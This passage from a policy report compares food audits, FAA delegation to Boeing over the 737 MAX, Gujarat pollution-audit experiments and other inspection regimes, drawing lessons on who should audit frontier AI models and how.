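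A different auditor from the same company visited on 25 July 2011. He noted that the farm was not using an antimicrobial in its wash water and that the hand-washing stations had no hot water, and awarded the farm 96%, again "superior". The first illness began on 31 July. CDC's *2011 Outbreak of Listeria Infections Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms* (2012), the federal public health agency's final count, lists 147 people ill in 28 states, 33 deaths and one miscarriage. A congressional report from January 2012 lists 30 deaths because officials had not yet attributed the last three to the outbreak.

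FDA inspectors reached the packing house on 10 September. Of the 39 samples they took from equipment and surfaces, 13 contained the outbreak strains of *Listeria*, a bacterium that thrives in cold, wet places. Samples from the fields were negative. FDA's *Environmental Assessment* (2011) describes dirt left on the washing and drying equipment after cleaning, water pooling on a floor that was hard to clean, and warm melons going straight into cold storage, where condensation could form.

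The auditor may have given the high score because he followed his instructions, not because he was dishonest or careless. According to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012), the head of Primus told congressional staff that its audits measured compliance with "current baseline industry standards", not best practice. Auditors took off points for breaking FDA regulations but not for ignoring FDA guidance. "Guidelines are opinions . . . regulations are law", Walzel said. The FDA had only draft guidance for cantaloupe processing, so an auditor with no financial interest could have used the same checklist and given a similar score.

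Even the guidance was unclear about whether water that passes over the melons only once must contain an antimicrobial such as chlorine. The FDA told the congressional investigators that the lack of chlorine was a probable cause of the contamination, and that the farm would have avoided it by following the guidance. But Bailin cites an industry analyst who found nothing in the guidance requiring an antimicrobial in single-pass water.

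### Where the public inspectors were

No state or federal inspector had visited the packing house before the outbreak. The farm had registered it with the FDA in 2010, and officials said they would have inspected it once every five to seven years, according to Food Safety News' *Letter From the Editor* (2011). Bill Marler, the publisher of Food Safety News, is a lawyer who represented victims. The FDA did not routinely inspect the produce industry.

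Staffing explains much of this. Bailin cites about 1,000 FDA inspectors for 421,000 produce facilities, while the Department of Agriculture had about 7,000 inspectors for 7,000 slaughterhouses and poultry plants. A food safety law signed in January 2011 called for an inspection of every high-risk facility within five years and at least one every three years after that. The FDA published its proposed rules for produce growers two years later, too late to protect the people who ate the melons.

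More public inspection might not have been enough either. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 public inspections of restaurants in Tennessee between 1993 and 2000. The inspectors did not depend on the restaurants for future business, yet restaurants that had outbreaks did not have worse average scores than the others. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92, so a restaurant's score may have depended heavily on who inspected it. None of the 12 most often cited violations was a critical hazard.

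### Does it matter who bears the loss?

One explanation for the contrast between UL and Jensen Farms is that certification works when the people who bear the loss control the certifier. Fire insurers paid for fire losses and sponsored UL. Food retailers seldom pay for illness, because investigators can rarely connect a sick person to a particular supplier. According to Timothy Lytton, a law professor and author of the food safety book *Outbreak* (2019), in The Leading Voices in Food's *Foodborne illness and the struggle for food safety* (2023), officials identify about 800 outbreaks a year in the United States, which account for a tiny share of an estimated 48 million illnesses. They find the food responsible in about 300 of these outbreaks and the root cause in three or four.

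Manufacturers pay UL just as growers pay food auditors, so who pays the certifier cannot fully explain why one system held and the other failed. A later section covers field experiments that measure how much the source of payment matters. Control over the certifier cannot fully explain the difference either. Frontera used Primus at the request of the retailers it supplied, so those retailers could have demanded a stricter audit, but they did not. Costco and Kraft supplemented auditors' reports with their own inspections and tests for microbes.

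After the outbreak showed the consequences of failure, retailers began to require auditors to sample surfaces and equipment, and many began testing melons themselves. Barfblog's *Hairnets and pole barns* reports that Kroger, facing a claim over a customer's death, brought its own claim against Primus for giving the farm a high score. This supports the idea that a buyer needs something to lose as well as the power to choose the auditor.

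UL's later history fits the explanation less well. Fire insurers no longer control it, and its testing business has been a listed company since 2024. If their control had been essential, the mark should have lost its value, but there is little sign that it has. OSHA's audits and the unannounced factory visits may now partly replace the insurers' control. However, the evidence that UL succeeded is limited. Much of the story comes from UL, and although the billions of products that carry its mark each year show that buyers trust it, they do not show how many fires it has prevented.

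Apart from incentives, the products also differ in how much a single test or visit can show. Toasters from the same production line are much alike, so testing a sample gives evidence about the rest. A packing house can become contaminated between visits, and Jensen Farms had installed its potato equipment in the same month as the audit. An AI model that its developer keeps updating is more like the packing house, because it can change after it is tested.

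Lytton has criticised auditors' conflicts of interest, but he does not want government inspectors to replace private auditors. He would rely more on private audits and liability insurers, and spend public money on tracing outbreaks. He compares food insurers to nineteenth-century fire insurers, who worked to prevent fires so that they would have fewer claims to pay. Tracing strengthens his proposal because it makes a supplier, and therefore its insurer, pay for an illness. But he concedes that neither companies nor officials can say how well their present food safety measures work, which makes it hard to know whether audits deserve the larger role.

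Good tracing allowed Jensen Farms to recall its melons 12 days after Colorado officials alerted the CDC on 2 September 2011. Tracing does not always go so well. *Regulatory responses to foodborne illness outbreaks in the United States*, a 2026 review, found that the time investigators needed to trace the food affected the size and length of recalls in two more recent outbreaks, linked to Boar's Head and Taylor Farms.

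## Aircraft: public certification carried out by the manufacturer's employees

Unlike the auditors who visited Jensen Farms, some employees of American aircraft makers have public powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for airliners and issues certificates, but it lets selected employees of Boeing and other manufacturers decide on its behalf whether many parts of an aircraft meet those rules. Airlines built an excellent safety record under this system before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

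### How a design gets its certificate

A new airliner model needs a type certificate, which approves the design. Each aircraft the factory then builds needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it.

The FAA and the manufacturer first settle which rules apply to the design, which is complicated when the design updates an old one. The 737 dates from 1967, and the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules dating from that year to 2012, when Boeing applied for certification. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. It can also ask for exceptions. Boeing argued that a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots deal with several warnings at once, would be impractical and expensive on the MAX, and the FAA agreed.

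The two sides then agree on the means of compliance, the methods the manufacturer will use to show that it meets each rule. Some of these are private standards. For the MAX, Boeing chose to follow system development guidelines from SAE International, an engineering society. The manufacturer writes certification plans and carries out analyses, simulator sessions and flight tests. Finally, an engineer compares the results with each rule and makes a "finding of compliance". That engineer can be an FAA official or a Boeing employee with FAA authority.

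After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the process handled interactions between separate changes poorly.

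### Forty-five officials and 1,500 delegates

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created its current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives these powers to a unit inside a company. The FAA meant to leave well-understood, low-risk work to the company and to concentrate on new or safety-critical work.

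By 2019 Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, some of them possibly in their first jobs. These engineers had to audit the unit and make the findings that the FAA had not delegated to it. The office had two technical staff on each Boeing aircraft programme.

The FAA at first let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification, including the plans that covered the software involved in both crashes, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

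### The first hazard assessment of MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them differently, which tended to make the nose rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original version activated only in sharp, high-speed turns that airline pilots seldom make.

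MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A false reading could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing had to rate the severity of this failure, because FAA guidance ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. A "catastrophic" failure, which could destroy the aircraft, should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For a "major" failure, which adds to the crew's work and reduces safety margins, the limit is about once in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

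Because an MCAS failure was rated major, the system could rely on a single sensor. A catastrophic rating would have forced Boeing to redesign it. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in a million flight hours. A system that relies on that sensor alone meets the limit for a major failure with a factor of 10 to spare, but misses the limit for a catastrophic failure by a factor of 1,000. If the system acts only when two independent sensors agree, both have to fail in the same hour, which would happen once in a trillion hours at these rates.

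Boeing had evidence against its assumption from the start. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, identifies at least six internal Boeing documents that mention this result. At least four of the employees who held FAA authority knew of it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

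In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's delegates also agreed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the previous 737 needed simulator training for the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and held options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

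### The change of March 2016

Flight tests showed that the MAX also handled badly at low speed as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a stronger MCAS that would work at low speed too. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, compared with 0.6 degrees before, and it could activate repeatedly. One of the managers, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the House committee that he had not known about the repeated activations, the single sensor or the simulator result.

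Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Boeing did not redo its safety assessment for the stronger version of MCAS. It considered high speed the critical case and reasoned that several activations were no worse than one because the crew would correct each one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the revision that preceded the low-speed change.

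Some of the delegates asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015 one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot during a test flight, a delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots and other colleagues discounted these concerns, and the delegate did not report them to the FAA.

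### What the FAA did not review

The FAA at first reserved review of the MCAS safety documents for its own engineers. Late in the process, it delegated final approval to Boeing, according to a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general (Insurance Journal, 2020). The FAA's engineers had little information in any case, because Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated some of them after the redesign. Boeing submitted only a summary of the hazard assessment, and did so too late for the FAA to influence the design.

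The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been redesigned, but key certification engineers did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Having more officials would not have solved this problem unless the flight-test staff had also told the decision-makers about the redesign.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log.

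Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for an uncontrolled stabiliser to the flight manual but let the MAX keep flying. In December it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 accidents over its lifetime. It began its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, and several of its certification engineers told the inspector general that they first saw a full picture of how the software worked during that analysis, The Columbian reported. FAA managers were still considering the analysis on 10 March, when another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

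### How far delegation was to blame

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "excessive" delegation, among other causes. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and concluded that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the authority stays engaged and supervises properly.

Airlines' safety record is a good argument for delegation. When the review reported in 2019, airlines worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and one passenger had died on a US airline in more than a decade. Better pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation contributed to this record, and many of the aircraft in service came from designs older than the ODA programme. Even so, the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that a manufacturer's employees cannot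 be trusted to make safety findings.

The FAA also could not realistically have done all the work itself. Its Boeing office would have needed to grow more than thirtyfold to match Boeing's unit, and many of the people who understand a new flight-control system well enough to judge it helped to develop it. The delegates' questions about MCAS suggest that they had this expertise.

Those questions stayed inside Boeing partly because of how it ran the unit. Delegates had to try to resolve problems within the unit first, and had to give it a summary of any technical conversation with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

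Public officials were also susceptible to pressure. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an internal FAA survey, 56% of certification staff thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Taking work back from Boeing would not have helped much if FAA managers then gave in to the company on the difficult cases.

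The more basic failure was that the FAA could no longer tell which judgements mattered. It planned to delegate routine matters and keep the dangerous or novel ones, but it had to sort them using Boeing's own descriptions. Boeing described MCAS as a modest addition whose failure would be tolerable, so the FAA judged it safe to delegate. The agency then had even less chance to learn that the description was wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not work out how anyone chose which items to present to the FAA's Boeing office, whereas some other authorities publish criteria such as novelty and past experience. The review's members believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer.

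A regulator can delegate a calculation and check a sample of the results. But to decide what to delegate, it needs enough independent knowledge to recognise when a small change has large consequences. Government evaluators placed inside AI companies would face the same difficulty, as would officials who delegate technical checks to AI systems.

### What Congress changed in 2020

When the FAA recertified the MAX in November 2020, it made the findings on the design changes itself rather than delegating them, according to HSToday. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which left delegation in place and tried to fix the flow of information.

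Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilot, and face penalties for knowingly withholding this information. For critical design features, the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave, such as a four-second reaction time, before it delegates the findings, unless the task is routine. The FAA also has to approve each delegate. Delegates may speak to FAA staff directly, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty.

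The act was less firm on crew alerting. It barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner design without a modern alerting system after a deadline in December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, and Congress exempted them that month in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. A manufacturer had again obtained an exception to a rule because its next product could not meet it, though the trade may have been reasonable, since pilots who fly several versions of an aircraft benefit from similar cockpits.

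In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the structure of Boeing's unit still did not give its members enough independence, and made 14 recommendations to the FAA. Two remained open in June 2026, including one to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology in old designs, which was the problem with MCAS.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The aircraft did not match its approved design, which was sound. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had recorded that the panel was opened, so nothing prompted an inspector to check the bolts.

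This failure is harder to blame on delegation, because the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and issued this aircraft's certificate itself. By the time of a final inspection, the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been. A public official at the end of the production line could do little about an error that workers had made and unintentionally covered up several weeks earlier.

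In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, mainly blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory staff. It also blamed the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) had already found those processes "not effective".

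After the blowout the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026). The cap was a stronger penalty than the agency's fines because a manufacturer under a production limit loses sales every month until it satisfies the regulator. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases, some of which concerned delegates who had acted for the company instead of the FAA. Its gross profits over the period of most of those violations exceeded $80 billion.

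### Delegation in 2025 and 2026

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. According to ArcaMax, the agency sought a further $3.1 million in fines from Boeing that September, partly because an employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX in the months around the blowout, despite the 2020 law against such pressure.

In the same month, the FAA began to return to Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates. It had also withdrawn this power for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From 29 September, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. In July 2026, the FAA restored Boeing's authority for all new aircraft of both types. Airways points out that the decision covers individual aircraft and does not affect the approval of designs.

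The FAA based its decision to let Boeing resume certifying new aircraft on an eight-month review, which found that Boeing's checks and the FAA's had produced comparable results, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. Having Boeing's delegates and FAA officials work in alternate weeks was a sensible way to test whether the delegates were more lenient. However, the delegates knew that the FAA was watching, and comparing final checks cannot reveal defects that neither side could see at that stage.

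The stronger argument for the change is that it frees FAA inspectors from final checks. The FAA expects to have them look for problems earlier in production, when an inspector could still see that a door plug had no bolts.

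## Field experiments on private auditors and public inspectors

The effects of inspection are hard to isolate in the histories of boilers, melons and aircraft, because new rules usually arrived alongside better technology or just after a disaster. Industries with hundreds or thousands of similar sites allow a cleaner comparison. Economists ran two field experiments on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat and used records from California and New York to study workplace inspections and vehicle tests.

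### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid a private auditing firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The scheme was strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. A factory that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

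Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

The economists worked with the Pollution Control Board on an experiment that covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors'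 readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again in both groups. The table below shows their estimates. The last two rows leave out factories that were also receiving extra public inspections.

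| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Rechecked readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Readings within the limit in the final survey | 57% | 60% |
| Average pollution in the final survey, in standard deviations from the recheck average | +0.076 | −0.135 |

Under the old system, auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a factory passes without looking suspiciously clean. The rechecks put only 19% of factories in that range and 59% over the limit, whereas auditors had reported 7% over it. The rechecks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had, which suggests that auditors often made up a convenient number instead of adjusting a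 real one.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the dust limit, while the rechecks found 14% in that range.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. On average, the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system than at factories under the old one. The result is therefore not explained by more honest firms choosing to work under the new system.

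### Honest reports and cleaner factories

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). One common measure of organic pollution in water had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre, so a cut of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories.

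The Board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a factory polluting at up to 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An accurate audit therefore seriously threatened the worst polluters, while a factory slightly over the limit could expect little more than a letter or a citation.

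The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were real, since other samples from the same factories were also far above average.

They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal new forms of cheating, such as collusion between auditors and the people who recheck their work.

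### Was it the money?

The experiment cannot show how much the source of payment matters by itself, because each factory under the new system received all the changes at once. With only 473 factories, the researchers could not test each change separately.

The researchers had good reasons to expect the parts of the reform to depend on one another. If a central fund paid auditors but factories still chose them, a lenient auditor would still win more work. Assigning auditors at random without rechecking their readings would leave room for bribes. Raising their pay without rechecks would let them keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

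Two weaker pieces of evidence suggest that checking the auditors had a separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, where the client still chose and paid them, apparently because they realised that those readings might be checked too.

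Gujarat later added random assignment and double-checking to its official guidelines, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from J-PAL, the research centre that helped run the study.

India's national audit rules of 2025 apply the lesson less fully. They provide for random allocation of auditors, according to Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, and forbid auditors to have financial ties to the companies they audit. But companies can still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The government wants private auditors partly because 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards are vacant. A former chairman of one board told Mongabay-India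 that the authorities would still have to act on any violations the auditors found.

### Vehicle testers who compete for customers

Random assignment stopped Gujarat's factories from shopping for a lenient auditor. In New York State, by contrast, car owners can choose among many private stations that the state licenses to test emissions. Most of these stations also repair cars. Because the price of a test is restricted, they cannot easily compete on price, but they can pass a car that should fail in the hope that its grateful owner will return for repairs.

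Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations. Stations with more rivals nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional rival, up to the sixth, made stations more lenient, but by a smaller amount than the one before. Competition increased leniency more at new stations than at established ones, probably because new stations had few regular customers and were at greater risk of closing. It had less effect on stations whose customers were unlikely to leave.

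The study was observational. Owners choose where to open stations, so areas with many stations might have cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues consider differences between vehicles a very unlikely explanation, and a change in testing technology supports their view. Cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test, which a mechanic could cheat by temporarily adjusting the car or testing a different one. From 2004, newer cars took a test that reads the car's computer. Competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. If the explanation were cleaner cars, the effect should not depend so much on how easy it was to cheat.

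*Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, found the same kind of clustering in vehicle emissions results that the Gujarat rechecks exposed. The number of results drops sharply at the legal threshold. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Competition between certifiers can keep prices down and shorten waiting times. But if customers also want to pass, competition gives honest certifiers a reason to become lenient. OSHA's audits of electrical laboratories have to control this risk.

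### Why extra inspections changed so little in Gujarat

Alongside the audit experiment, the same four economists tested public inspection. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate for one group of factories and required the Pollution Control Board to choose the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more often than the others.

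The officials were already fairly good at choosing which factories to visit. Half of the factories received less than one inspection a year, while the ones officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. The Board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators, so a visit to a moderately dirty factory gave its owner little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

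Suppose 10 out of 100 factories are extreme violators, and when officials choose which factories to visit, they know enough to reach one on 30% of visits. Random visits would reach one about 10% of the time. If only extreme violators fear the penalty enough to clean up, the officials' visits achieve three times as much as random ones.

The economists built a more detailed model of how officials choose factories and how factories respond, and used the experiment to estimate its main quantities. Simulating the model, they too found that inspections reduced pollution three times as much when officials chose the factories as when the same number of inspections were assigned at random. This figure depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the experiment.

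The two Gujarat experiments seem to disagree about random assignment because they randomized different decisions. In the audit experiment, a random draw decided which auditor visited a factory, so the factory could not pick a friendly one. In the inspection experiment, a random draw decided which factories got an extra visit, so officials could not use what they knew about the likely offenders. A regulator can assign auditors at random and still let inspectors choose which factories to visit.

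In Gujarat, the benefits of letting inspectors choose which factories to visit outweighed, on average, the risk that they would leave a friend's factory alone. But the officials' information about pollution was still poor, and the economists found that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Private audits could have supplied some of that information if the Board had trusted them, but it regarded the old reports as useless for enforcement and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

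### Random inspections of California workplaces

Random inspections had a larger effect in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied inspections by Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator. It compared 409 workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

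From 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, so recent accidents did not determine which workplaces got these inspections. This avoided a problem in earlier research. Inspectors often visit after an accident, and a workplace's injury rate usually falls after a bad year whether or not anyone inspects it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute that fall to the inspection. The researchers matched each randomly chosen workplace with another in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in size when there were several.

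The researchers also counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order the employer to keep better records, which can make an inspection appear to increase injuries. An inspection gives employers no new reason to record compensation claims differently.

Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) put average compensation costs at about $25,000 a year per employer, so a 26% reduction would save around $6,600 a year. His estimate of the benefit to society, roughly $230,000 over five years per inspection, relies on many assumptions about lost wages and indirect costs.

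The study found no sign of the job losses that critics of workplace regulation had feared. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had failed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Employment was an estimated 2.7% higher at inspected firms (95% confidence interval −0.5% to 5.8%). The estimate for sales was much less precise, and the data are consistent with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

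Random visits worked better in California than in Gujarat, probably partly because Cal/OSHA drew its random sample only from dangerous industries, so it had already done some targeting. Another likely reason is that the extra visits in Gujarat added to a fairly active inspection system. Nearly four in five of the factories that filed audits had been inspected in the year before the experiment.

Employers also bear part of the cost of injuries through compensation and lost work, whereas much of the harm from a factory's waste water falls on people downstream. An employer may therefore fix a hazard once an inspector points it out, even if the fine is small. Levine lists correcting violations, information from the inspector and greater awareness of safety among the possible reasons for the improvement. The study does not separate these from the effect of penalties.

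Three older studies found no link between federal workplace inspections and injuries, though none used a randomized comparison. The California study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees, under one regulator, and did not measure whether the threat of inspection made other workplaces safer.

### What the results can say about frontier AI

None of these studies compared private auditors directly with public inspectors, so they do not show that either group is better. In the studies, the same private auditors reported more truthfully when the audited firm could no longer choose or pay them and someone rechecked their work. Public inspection in Gujarat achieved most when officials could visit the likely offenders and impose serious penalties for what they found. Honest audit reports also changed little at factories that had no reason to fear penalties.

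Frontier AI lacks several features that made these studies possible. The Gujarat audits involved hundreds of factories and dozens of auditing firms, while only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. A regulator could not divide so few companies into two groups and expect a reliable comparison.

Because there are few AI companies, each one also matters more to its auditor. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 factories a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client would lose about 7% of its work, while an AI evaluator with four equal clients would lose a quarter. Duflo and colleagues suggest that having fewer, larger auditors can help, because a large auditor has a reputation to protect, but they add, based on recent American history, that this is not enough without public oversight.

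Measurement is a harder problem for AI audits. Two competent teams in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, so a large and repeated gap between their readings suggested that one of them was wrong. Evaluators of AI models have no such agreed instrument. If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the first one missed, the first may have been lenient, or the second may have had a better method or more time. A bonus for accuracy is difficult to design without a trusted result to compare with the auditor's.

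AI audits are in one respect easier to recheck than factory audits. A factory's waste water can change in the ten days or so between an audit and a recheck, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first team tested. The second team would need access to that copy, along with the same safeguards and tools.

Rotating auditors every year may also suit factories better than AI companies. A visit to a factory took about a day, but an evaluator may need months to learn how a company's models and internal systems work. For complex settings such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. The client still would not choose the auditor, and the auditor would have more time to use what they had learned.

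These differences may favour a larger role for the state. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where checks were costly, information was sensitive, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They also did more in industries with only a few large firms. For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model tests, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could handle more of the checks on company governance and security, under public oversight.

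But their comparison describes who audits and does not measure how well the auditing works. They class aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, yet the 737 MAX showed how little the responsible officials can know even in such an industry.

Random rechecks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to adapt, because they require many tests rather than many developers. A regulator could have another team repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. With enough repeated tests, the regulator could see whether the evaluator's mistakes tended to favour the client.

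## European product safety law: from breast implants to the AI Act

In the European Union, manufacturers choose and pay the private bodies that certify many of their products, from lifts to pacemakers, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the experiment. Private committees write most of the technical rules. This method lets a company sell one design across the whole EU, but it failed to stop a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), from filling breast implants with industrial silicone for about nine years. The EU's AI Act applies the same method to AI systems it classes as high-risk.

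### From essential requirements to the CE mark

For many products, EU law sets only essential requirements, which are broad aims for health and safety. Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, traces this approach to the 1980s, when officials worried that detailed legislation could not keep up with innovation. Industry experts also understood the technical problems better than legislators did.

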